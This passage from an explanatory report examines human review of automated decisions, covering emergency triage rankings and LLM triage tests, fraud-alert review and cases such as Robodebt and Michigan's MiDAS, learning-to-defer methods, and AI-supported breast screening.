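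### Harm from a wrong place in the queue

A wrong ranking can harm a patient even if no clinician accepts a wrong diagnosis. Suppose one doctor sees patients for 15 minutes each. A woman with an early heart attack should be second in line and wait 15 minutes, but the software ranks her ninth, so she waits two hours. The doctor diagnoses her correctly as soon as he sees her, but the extra 105-minute wait has already harmed her.

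Seven other patients each moved up one place and waited 15 minutes less, which also adds up to 105 minutes. The department's average waiting time is therefore the same as it would have been with the right order. To find the error, the hospital would have to check how long patients who later turned out to be seriously ill had waited.

The patient's wait doubles from two hours to four if two people who rank above her arrive each hour. The doctor sees four patients an hour, so the queue of eight ahead of her shrinks by only two. A second assessment could move her up the queue, but *Exploring an AI-driven dynamic triage system for real-time patient risk reassessment* describes conventional triage as static and often unable to detect that a waiting patient is getting worse.

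Even a useful model can rank many seriously ill people low. *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives* ranked past emergency calls by predicted risk. The top 20% contained 51.9% of the patients with critical outcomes, far better than chance, but almost 1,200 such patients ranked lower. Some of this was unavoidable because about 24% of the calls had critical outcomes, so even a perfect ranking could have placed only about 83% of those calls in the top 20%. The ranking was retrospective, so it didn't delay anyone's care.

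Radiology departments use similar rankings to decide which scans to read first. The review *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging* cites an early test in which reordering cut the time to report critical chest X-rays from about 56 minutes to 11. Whether faster reports help patients depends on the care that follows.

Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, studied 93,326 X-rays that primary-care staff had requested at five NHS trusts. On randomly chosen days, AI software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the reading list. The median time to a report fell from 47 to 34 hours. The median time to a CT scan, the next step, stayed at 53 days. Patients with lung cancer received their diagnosis after a median of 44 days instead of 46, a difference that could easily be due to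 chance. The researchers think the reports did not arrive early enough to change the later steps, and that hospitals had little spare capacity for scans and appointments.

Reordering did not visibly lengthen the longest waits either. A quarter of reports took more than 93 hours on days with reordering, compared with 99 hours on other days. But those figures cover all X-rays, and the patients at risk are the few with cancer whose X-rays the software classed as normal. They made up 55 of the 558 people diagnosed. The radiologist still noticed something abnormal in 22 of these cases, and the median time to diagnosis for those 22 was 50 days, compared with 38 when the radiologist and the software both flagged the X-ray. That difference could be due to chance. The figures also combine days with and without reordering, so the difference cannot be attributed to the patients' place in the queue.

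### Symptom checkers and language models

Patients triage themselves when they use a symptom checker, often before a clinician knows they are ill. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. The studies it reviewed defined these errors differently, which accounts for some of the range.

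There is little evidence on whether patients follow such advice. The review cites a study in which 60% of users who received overcautious advice intended to follow it, but this was apparently six people out of ten. In another study, 53% of the patients whom the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have ignored good advice, while others may have received care elsewhere or never needed it.

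Language models now give triage advice too. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for consumers in January 2026, and *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 60 written cases in 16 variations each. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

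This 52% failure rate is based on only two conditions. Severe asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and a dangerous complication of diabetes accounted for the other five. In a supplementary test with stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta, none of the 128 responses underestimated the urgency. The model seems to triage textbook emergencies correctly but to have trouble with conditions whose danger lies in how they are likely to develop. In one asthma case, its explanation identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early warning sign and then played it down.

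Other people's complacency could also affect its recommendations. When the case mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor, the recommended urgency changed in 13.3% of borderline responses, compared with 3.3% otherwise. Not all of these changes were towards less urgent care.

Later models have also under-triaged serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models with questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. The cases differ from those in the ChatGPT Health test, so the lower rates do not prove that the technology has improved.

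The older kind of symptom checker is not necessarily safer than a chatbot. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared the NHS 111 online checker with ChatGPT and Gemini on a small set of cases that included five emergencies. Both chatbots sent all five to an emergency department. The NHS checker sent four and told the fifth patient, who had a sudden eye condition, to phone a nurse, who might have caught the error. However, both chatbots were too cautious about a kidney infection.

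Overall accuracy depends heavily on the cases chosen. Six language models averaged 89% in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, where half of the cases needed immediate emergency care. A program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50% on those cases, and far less on a typical group of people looking up their symptoms.

### Deferring to software or ignoring it

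In triage, there is clearer evidence that clinicians ignore good advice than that they defer to bad advice. The Copenhagen trial recorded this in real calls, and a later simulation points the same way. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 231 emergency doctors in Türkiye a series of chest X-rays, some with a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung, which can collapse it). When the pneumothorax was hard to see, doctors initially missed it 339 times. In 128 of those cases (38%), they said they would not order a CT scan even after the software marked the right spot. These numbers are approximate, because 30% of all the answer pairs in the study were logically inconsistent.

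This imbalance exists partly because researchers have mostly looked for under-reliance. Blomberg and colleagues removed the false alerts from their analysis, and Cırıl and colleagues used only images on which the software was right, so neither study could have found clinicians following wrong advice. In the Swedish trial, where this could be detected, at least 73% of the software's wrong picks went uncorrected.

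A clinician's incentives also depend on which way the software is wrong. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who considers a thyroid nodule harmless after software has flagged it as suspicious. To overrule the flag, the doctor must write a justification, reassure the patient and risk liability if the software was right. Agreeing leads to a biopsy the patient may not need.

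A wrong "non-urgent" rating is more dangerous than a wrong "urgent" one, and agreeing with it takes no effort in a crowded department. The alert trials studied what people do when software raises an alarm, so they did not examine this kind of deference. Measuring it would require following up the patients whom nurses sent to wait, with and without the software's advice.

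## Fraud review

A false alarm from triage software gives a patient care she did not need, but one from fraud software can leave a bank customer or benefit claimant without access to her own money, or facing a demand for money she never owed. How easily she can undo the mistake depends largely on what kind of organisation flagged her.

### From a score to a block or an accusation

When a payment's score sends it for review at a bank or online shop, an investigator checks details such as the delivery address, the device and the card's history, then approves the payment, blocks it or passes it to a senior colleague. A customer whose legitimate payment fails usually notices at once and can phone the bank.

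Anti-money-laundering (AML) review is slower and less visible. As *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes, the analyst decides whether a pattern of transactions has an innocent explanation, needs deeper investigation or should be reported as suspicious. The report goes to a national financial intelligence unit. Many countries forbid the bank to tell the customer about it, so the customer has no chance to point out an error.

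A benefit agency's fraud review typically starts with a discrepancy between what a claimant reported and what an employer or the tax office reported. The agency may ask her to explain, then decide that she owes a debt or a fraud penalty and deduct the money from later payments. She can appeal, but that may take months and require payslips from years ago. Depending on the agency's process, an employee checks the discrepancy before the agency writes to her, after she complains, or not at all.

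### A thousand alerts for 150 frauds

Suppose a bank processes 100,000 payments, of which 200 are fraudulent, and its system flags 1,000.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 98,950 | 99,000 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The system detects 75% of fraudulent payments and wrongly flags only 0.85% of honest ones. Because fraud is rare, only 15% of the payments it flags are fraudulent, close to the 18% precision of Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest alerts. A reviewer who confirms every flag blocks 850 honest payments for every 1,000 flagged.

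At four minutes an alert, the queue takes about 67 hours, and the reviewer finds a fraud every 27 minutes on average. Reviewers never see the 50 frauds that were not flagged. Checking unflagged payments at random would find one fraud for every 132 hours of work, so no bank will find many of them that way.

Precision can look much better in a test than in live use. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) warns of this in its own results, because 20% of its test cases were suspicious, far more than a bank would see. If 20% of payments were fraudulent and the system in the table kept the same two rates, about 96% of its alerts would be correct instead of 15%. A bank should therefore ask how much fraud the test data contained when it reads a vendor's precision figure.

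### What analysts did with scores and explanations

Two linked experiments tested how model scores and explanations affect professional fraud analysts. Both used the same three analysts and real payments at one online retailer, and both involved researchers from Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. The analysts saw only payments that were hard to classify, which the retailer's model scored from 500 to 617 out of 1,000. The retailer automatically approved payments with lower scores, about 82% of the total, and rejected those with higher scores, about 3%.

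In the first experiment, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave the analysts only the payment details at first, then added the model's score, and finally added an explanation listing the six facts that had moved the score most. The explanations came from three widely used methods. The researchers selected the payments so that half were fraudulent, and the analysts could only accept or decline them.

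*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test under conditions closer to the analysts' real work. The experiment kept the actual 15% fraud rate among reviewed payments, let analysts escalate doubtful cases, and used 500 payments per condition instead of 200 or 300. It also measured the money lost through wrong decisions.

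| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time per case, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Time per case, 2022 | Money lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| Details, score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 43.0–50.3 s | 80.9–83.2% | 57.7–67.3 s | 9.7–11.6% |

In the first experiment, the score made the analysts faster but cut their accuracy to about chance, and explanations seemed to restore some of it. In the second, the score made them faster and more accurate, while explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions. A manager who had read only the first paper might have bought explanation software to fix a loss of accuracy that the score does not cause in normal work.

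The different fraud rate does not fully explain the reversal. If the analysts in the first experiment had made errors at the same rates in a queue with 15% fraud, their accuracy would still have been lower with the score (roughly 72%) than without it (roughly 77%). Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts used to seeing little fraud may have judged badly when half the cases were fraudulent. Chance is another possible explanation, since the first experiment had only 200 payments in each of its first two stages and its drop in accuracy was of borderline significance (p = 0.08).

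Accuracy also means little at a realistic fraud rate. An analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition, and would stop no fraud at all. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore weighted each error by its cost to the retailer:

share of money lost = (3 × value of fraud approved + 0.8 × value of honest payments blocked) / (4 × value of all honest payments)

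Approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs an estimated $300, including fees, penalties and the further fraud it attracts. Blocking an honest one costs an estimated $80, counting the present sale and future purchases worth three times as much. The fraud score helped analysts mainly by stopping them from blocking honest payments, which is the cheaper error. They caught about half of the fraud with or without it, so the money lost hardly changed.

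These costs can be applied to the 1,000 alerts in the earlier example, which also contain 15% fraud. If every payment is worth $100, blocking all of them costs $68,000 and approving all of them costs $45,000, so confirming every flag is worse than ignoring the alerts. Analysts with the error rates from the second experiment would approve about 76 frauds, about half of the total, and block about 102 honest payments, at a cost of about $31,000. Their review would still save $14,000 compared with ignoring the alerts, which should easily pay for the 67 hours of work.

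The second experiment also included fake explanations, which listed either randomly chosen facts or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address. Analysts rated these as poorer information but performed about as well with them as with the real ones. With one of the real explanation methods, they felt sure of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% when they had the score alone, but their decisions were no better. The applicants in the FCA's credit experiment also misjudged which explanations helped them.

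Three analysts at one retailer cannot represent the whole profession. In both experiments the analysts worked first without the score and then with it, so practice may explain part of the gain in speed, but it cannot account for their slowing down when they were later given explanations. Neither experiment measured over-reliance directly, because a middling score gives an analyst no clear recommendation to follow.

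### Recent work on money-laundering alerts

*Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* cites industry estimates that over 95% of alerts from conventional monitoring rules are false. AI models can reduce this share, but even a large cut in false alerts may lower it only slightly. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review, cites a study in which AI produced 30% fewer false alerts than traditional rules. If 950 of a bank's 1,000 alerts are false, a 30% cut leaves 665 false alerts and 50 correct ones, so 93% are still false. The bank saves many hours, but its analysts have almost as much reason as before to expect the next alert to be false.

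*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) estimates the staffing needs of a hypothetical payment service, assuming that each alert takes 20 minutes to review and each analyst has six productive hours in a shift. A model set to raise few but reliable alerts would produce about 255 a day, enough to occupy 12 to 14 analysts. The rule-based system would produce about 533,000 a day, so analysts could review only an arbitrary selection. With so few alerts, however, the model finds only a small part of the laundering, leaving the rest to tips, shared intelligence and audits.

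Language models now also write the case notes that analysts read. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen funds. In one month of live use with three analysts, the share of productive alerts rose from 61% to over 89%, and monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. By these figures, false alerts fell from about 82 to about 33, and the analysts found twice as many mules.

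The improvement may be real, but analysts now read a fluent account of why each customer looked suspicious before judging the alert. If an alert counts as "productive" when an analyst confirms it, more persuasive notes could raise the figure even if the model is no better. The analysts said the notes reduced their mental effort, which could mean they found the evidence sooner or looked for less of it. Giving the same alerts to a second group of analysts without the notes would help separate these explanations.

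In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators at a financial technology company rated suspicious activity reports drafted by an AI, giving them 70% for completeness and 61% for time saved. The study did not test whether investigators with a finished draft were less likely to conclude that the customer had done nothing wrong.

Auditors of financial statements can also ignore good alerts. They are less likely to follow up warnings from data analysis if they did not help develop the tests, according to AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*. Staff at a bank that buys its alert system from a vendor may be similarly reluctant.

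### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government reclaimed welfare payments using Robodebt, an automated scheme that involved no machine learning. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the scheme took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

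Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while claiming. Her annual income is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The formula therefore assigns A$1,000 of income to each of the 13 fortnights when she had none, so the government appears to have overpaid her.

She then had to explain the discrepancy, and if she did not, the government declared a debt. People often had to find bank statements and payslips going back several years, although the department could have demanded those documents itself, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. In the scheme's online phase, no employee meaningfully checked the calculation or the notice before it went out, according to a royal commission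 finding quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023).

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Federal Court of Australia refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts. The latest settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death.

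Robodebt, which often appears in discussions of automation bias, failed mainly because its method was unlawful, not because caseworkers deferred to it. The scheme averaged people's income, but the law required officials to use a person's actual fortnightly income. Government lawyers raised this problem in 2014, before the scheme began. The proposal that then went to cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. A caseworker who checked every sum would have found the arithmetic correct. Making the scheme lawful required a change of policy, although more careful review could have helped individuals.

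The government has borne most of the financial consequences so far. It settled a class action for A$112 million in 2021, and in June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million. The second claim alleged misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. The parties settled, so no trial decided that claim.

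Few individuals have faced consequences. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled another department while officials were preparing the cabinet proposal. The other had misled the ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, during a 2017 inquiry into the scheme. The *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* says the anti-corruption commission referred neither for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal court.

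### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the national data protection authority later found its use unlawful. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system did not show them why a score was high. They could therefore check a parent's papers but could not judge whether the suspicion had any basis.

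The harshest part of the process was the repayment policy. Parents had to document their childcare costs, and if they could not account for even a small part, the administration often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019. Many parents whom the model had not selected also came under suspicion through investigations of entire childcare agencies. A better model would have spared some families an investigation, but those it still selected would have faced the same demand for full repayment.

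The affair harmed tens of thousands of parents, many of whom owed more than they could repay. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry blamed the government, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned the following month. The data protection authority later fined the tax administration.

Amsterdam's city government tried to avoid repeating earlier problems when it built Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background too often, so the developers adjusted it. When the city tried the adjusted model on real applications in 2023, it found bias against other groups instead and abandoned the project. The trial cost money and produced no working system, but the city found the bias before giving the model a permanent role.

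### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency let a software system, MiDAS, decide whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). MiDAS did not use machine learning but applied programmed rules to discrepancies in claimants' records. Claimants who later sued said the system could treat an unanswered questionnaire as grounds for a finding of fraud, leaving them to prove their innocence.

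MiDAS ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015. The agency has acknowledged that it falsely accused about 20,000 people in that time, some of whom faced criminal charges, according to the magazine Government Technology. The news site Bridge Michigan puts the number of people wrongly flagged at 40,000. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and that 93% of those the state reviewed were wrong.

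In 2014 the agency also failed to give accused people proper notice, which prevented them from appealing in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Those who did appeal faced a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

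In the autumn of 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings. Another group of cases suggests that this might not have been enough. Employees had played some part in about 28,000 other fraud findings. The agency reversed about 47.5% of those it reviewed in the first months of 2017, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

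The error rate was 93% without human involvement and 47.5% with it, but human involvement may not explain the difference, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. The figures also do not show what the employees did. Some may have investigated thoroughly, and others may have merely confirmed what the system proposed. Still, thousands of people were wrongly accused even though an employee was involved in their cases.

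The state agreed to broad reforms in 2017, settled a class action with claimants in 2022, and awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS. During the pandemic it made the opposite mistake. Officials turned off anti-fraud checks to speed up payments, and the state paid more than $3.3 billion to people with no record of work or wages there, according to an audit reported by The Washington Times (2023).

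Flagging people without deciding their cases can also harm them. In December 2022, the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had paid nothing on nearly 80% of the claims involved, according to the news service Michigan Capitol Confidential. Some of those claims were presumably fraudulent, but honest claimants in the same queue also went without money, even though nobody had formally accused them of anything.

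### When an unchallenged accusation looks like proof

A fraud system can make many false accusations for years and still appear to work well in its records. A person who receives a repayment demand may pay because she cannot find her old payslips, fears prosecution or does not know that she can appeal. A bank customer whose account is frozen may give up and open one elsewhere. An organisation that counts every case without a successful challenge as confirmed fraud will record both people as guilty.

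Suppose a benefit agency accuses 1,000 people of fraud, of whom 150 committed it. Of the 850 innocent people, 85 appeal and win, and the other 765 pay. None of the 150 fraudsters overturns the decision. The agency then records 915 confirmed frauds, a success rate of 91.5%, although only 15% of the people it accused committed fraud. A model trained on these records would learn from 765 innocent people wrongly labelled as fraudsters, just as a credit model can learn from wrongful refusals.

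Robodebt shows how large this effect could be. The government recovered money from about 88% of the people it accused, partly by taking it from their benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Someone who treated recovery as confirmation that the debts were real could have concluded that the unlawful scheme was very accurate.

Missed cases distort the records in the other direction. A cardholder who notices a strange payment will usually report it, so a bank eventually learns about much of the card fraud its system missed. Money laundering has no direct victim and can go undetected for longer, as *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) notes. An analyst who wrongly dismisses a laundering alert may never learn of the mistake.

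Appeals provide better evidence than repayments, but they come from a small and unusual group. In Michigan, judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the state had to reopen cases itself to find out how many of the other accusations were wrong.

An organisation also has to act on the appeals it loses. Australia's administrative tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging, but the government kept using it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for alerting senior officials to tribunal cases that raise important legal issues. It also recommended giving frontline staff better ways to report problems and generally pausing collection of a debt while the person disputes it.

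A fraud department can improve its records by labelling cases separately as "proved", "admitted", "repaid without dispute" or "no response". It should not use the last two groups to train or judge a model until someone has investigated a random sample of them. A benefit agency would have to obtain the payslips for that sample itself, because the people in it did not or could not produce them.

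## Deciding which cases a person should review

Having a person check every decision takes time, and a reviewer can turn a right decision into a wrong one. An organisation should therefore be able to justify review for each kind of case. A simple rule is to send a case to a person when the expected loss from the machine's decision exceeds the expected loss from the person's decision plus the cost of the review.

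### Comparing the cost of errors with the cost of review

Let m be the probability that the machine's decision is wrong, p the probability that the decision is wrong after a person has reviewed it, L the loss from an error, and c the cost of a review. Review is worthwhile if

mL > pL + c, or equivalently m − p > c / L.

Suppose software at a bank decides requests for small overdrafts. A wrong decision costs £500 on average and a review costs £6. Review therefore saves money only if it lowers the error rate by more than 1.2 percentage points (6 / 500).

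| Kind of case | Software's error rate | Error rate after review | Cost per case without review | Cost per case with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 1.5% | £10 | £13.50 |
| Uncertain, reviewer judges independently | 30% | 20% | £150 | £106 |
| Uncertain, reviewer sees the recommendation first | 30% | 28.3% | £150 | £147.50 |

The reviewer is more accurate than the software in the easy cases, but she prevents only one error in every 200 reviews, so the bank spends £1,200 to save £500. If she judges independently in the uncertain cases, she prevents one error in every ten reviews, and the bank spends £60 to save £500.

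In the last row, she sees the recommendation first, corrects only 15% of the software's errors and overturns 4% of its right answers. The software's errors remain in 25.5% of cases, and she adds new ones in 2.8% (4% of the 70% that the software got right). The gain from review falls from £44 a case to £2.50. These rates are invented, but the Swedish ambulance dispatchers also left at least 73% of their software's wrong picks uncorrected.

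With a reviewer like this, review pays only if

0.15m − 0.04(1 − m) > 0.012,

which means the software has to be wrong in more than about 27% of cases. Judging independently probably takes longer than looking over a recommendation, but the bank could spend up to £47.50 on each independent review before it did worse than with the £6 one.

Average error rates can hide the difference between easy and uncertain cases. If 9,000 of the requests are easy and 1,000 are uncertain, the software is wrong in 4.8% of cases overall and an independent reviewer in 3.35%. A manager who saw only these averages would send every request to review, which would cut the total cost from £240,000 to £227,500. Reviewing only the uncertain cases would cut it to £196,000.

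The software's uncertainty is not enough to select cases, though. If the reviewer would also be wrong in 30% of the uncertain ones, each review wastes £6. If an error in some of the easy cases costs £5,000, the reviewer's half-point advantage is worth £25 per case, so she should review those cases even though the software is nearly always right about them. When reviewers don't have time for every case that passes the test, they should start with those that offer the largest expected saving per minute.

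### Learning to defer

The bank could draw these bands by hand or train a model to choose which cases to hand over to a person. In rejection learning, an older method, the model is given a fixed penalty for each case it hands over, so it hands over those where its confidence is low. The method doesn't account for how well the reviewer is likely to do on them.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer, which replaces rejection learning's fixed penalty for passing a case to a person with that person's expected loss on the case. For example, a model may be poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. The two methods give the same result only if the person does equally well on every case.

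Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived that when all errors count equally, the model should ideally hand over a case if the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. The cost of review can be subtracted from the person's chance of being right. In the bank's uncertain cases, 80% minus 1.2% is more than the software's 70%, so the reviewer should decide them. In the easy cases, 98.5% minus 1.2% is less than 98%, so the software should decide them. This is the same as the cost rule, except that a model can apply it to each case instead of to a whole band.

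To train such a model, Mozannar and Sontag treat "hand over" as one more possible answer. The model divides its probability among all the answers, and for each past case it receives the penalty

−log P(right answer) − k × log P(hand over),

where k is 1 if the person got that case right and 0 if not. Every case teaches the model the right answer, and cases that the person got right also teach it to hand over. They prove that a flexible enough model that minimises the expected penalty will follow the ideal rule.

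Training the two parts together also lets a simple model specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases and an expert who is always right about the larger one. A simple model trained on everyone may fit neither group well, but one that leaves the larger group to the expert can be fitted to the smaller one. However, such a model may be very poor at the expert's cases, so an organisation could not safely fall back on it when the expert is ill.

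The training data must include, for each past case, the facts the model can see, the true outcome and the person's decision. Lenders do not know whether the people they refused would have repaid. The recorded decisions may also be misleading, because a reviewer who saw recommendations in the past may decide differently without them. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, which would provide more data but hide differences between reviewers.

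The early tests provide little evidence about real reviewers. Madras and colleagues used real records of defendants and patients but simulated the decision-makers with other models that had extra information. In one test, they randomly reversed 30% of the simulated person's decisions about younger defendants. The deferring model learned to refer fewer of those cases to the simulated person, and the best combinations of the two were more accurate than either alone. A real reviewer's weaknesses are unlikely to follow a single characteristic, such as age, so neatly. Mozannar and Sontag used some human judgements of everyday images, but their experts for chest X-rays were also simulated.

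Both methods also assume that the people and the cases stay the same. Suppose the bank's experienced reviewer leaves, and her replacement is wrong in 32% of the uncertain cases. Each reviewed case now costs an average of £166, compared with £150 if the software decides alone, but the model keeps sending these cases for review. Or suppose a recession raises the software's error rate on "easy" cases from 2% to 6%. If reviewers would still be wrong in only 1.5% of them, review would now save an average of £16.50 a case, but no reviewer sees those cases. Researchers are still working on such problems. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), for example, deals with experts who vary.

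The choice of cases may itself affect reviewers' skills. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that automating routine diagnoses leaves clinicians with only the hardest ones and erodes their expertise. Their paper is an opinion piece and doesn't measure lost skill, but an organisation can guard against the risk cheaply. If the bank sent a random 2% of its easy cases to reviewers, the 180 reviews would cost £1,080 a year and give staff some ordinary cases to practise on. If the bank could establish the right answers, the reviews would also reveal about 4 software errors in a normal year and about 11 after the recession, enough of a change to prompt a closer look.

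### When a person and an AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

On average, pairs of a person and an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two partners by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Pairs outperformed both partners by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better alone, but when the AI was better alone, adding a person reduced its performance by 0.54.

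Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same set-up for different tasks. When classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but they did not test this.

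These results support giving people the cases they handle better than the software, although the results compare whole tasks, not different cases within a task. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. In those experiments, the two together did slightly better on average than the better of the two alone, but the estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with a substantial loss or a large gain. The meta-analysis therefore shows that the usual arrangement often gives disappointing results, but it doesn't establish that dividing the work is better.

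A later reanalysis suggests that the results may also have been poor because participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) found that only 10 of the meta-analysis's 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases and no practice.

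Human-AI pairs did slightly better than the better partner working alone when they received feedback and slightly worse when they didn't, but neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. The contrast was larger in experiments where people also saw explanations of the AI's advice. Pairs without feedback did worse than the better partner by 0.31 standard deviations, while pairs with feedback did better by 0.30, though that gain is uncertain. None of these studies randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between them could be responsible. Green and Chen's loan experiment did assign it randomly, and seeing each outcome did not help. Berger and colleagues themselves warn that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning, and a loan officer may wait years to see a default.

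Reviewers may also do worst where review is most needed. According to Lee and colleagues, a study by Sele and Chugunova showed that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. The pattern is not universal, since Allegheny County's child-welfare screeners often resisted faulty scores. Where it holds, the bank cannot use one correction rate for every case. Suppose the software is wrong in 40% of cases in a difficult group. A reviewer who corrects 15% of its errors and overturns 4% of its right answers saves the bank £12 a case after her cost. If she corrects only 8% of the errors, the bank loses £2 a case. The bank would need to measure the correction rate in each band before deciding which cases to send to reviewers.

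### How Swedish breast screening divided the work by risk

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish trial mentioned earlier, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), used software to select examinations for a second reading. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the scores, and for scores of 8 and above they could also see marks on suspicious areas.

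*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a safety analysis of the first 80,000 women by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, shows that the cancers were unevenly distributed among the women screened with AI.

| Risk score | Radiologists per examination | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
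| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | about 210 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | about 14 |

The second readings went to the 7% of women who had 85% of the detected cancers. If a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume, finding one cancer took about 100 hours of reading in the lowest-risk group and about half an hour in the highest-risk group. The software scored examinations by cancer risk, not by the uncertainty of its predictions. That suits a second reading because missing a cancer is much worse than recalling a healthy woman for more tests.

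The table counts only the cancers that radiologists found. To see whether radiologists missed more cancers with fewer readings, the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, which narrowly rules out an increase of more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set.

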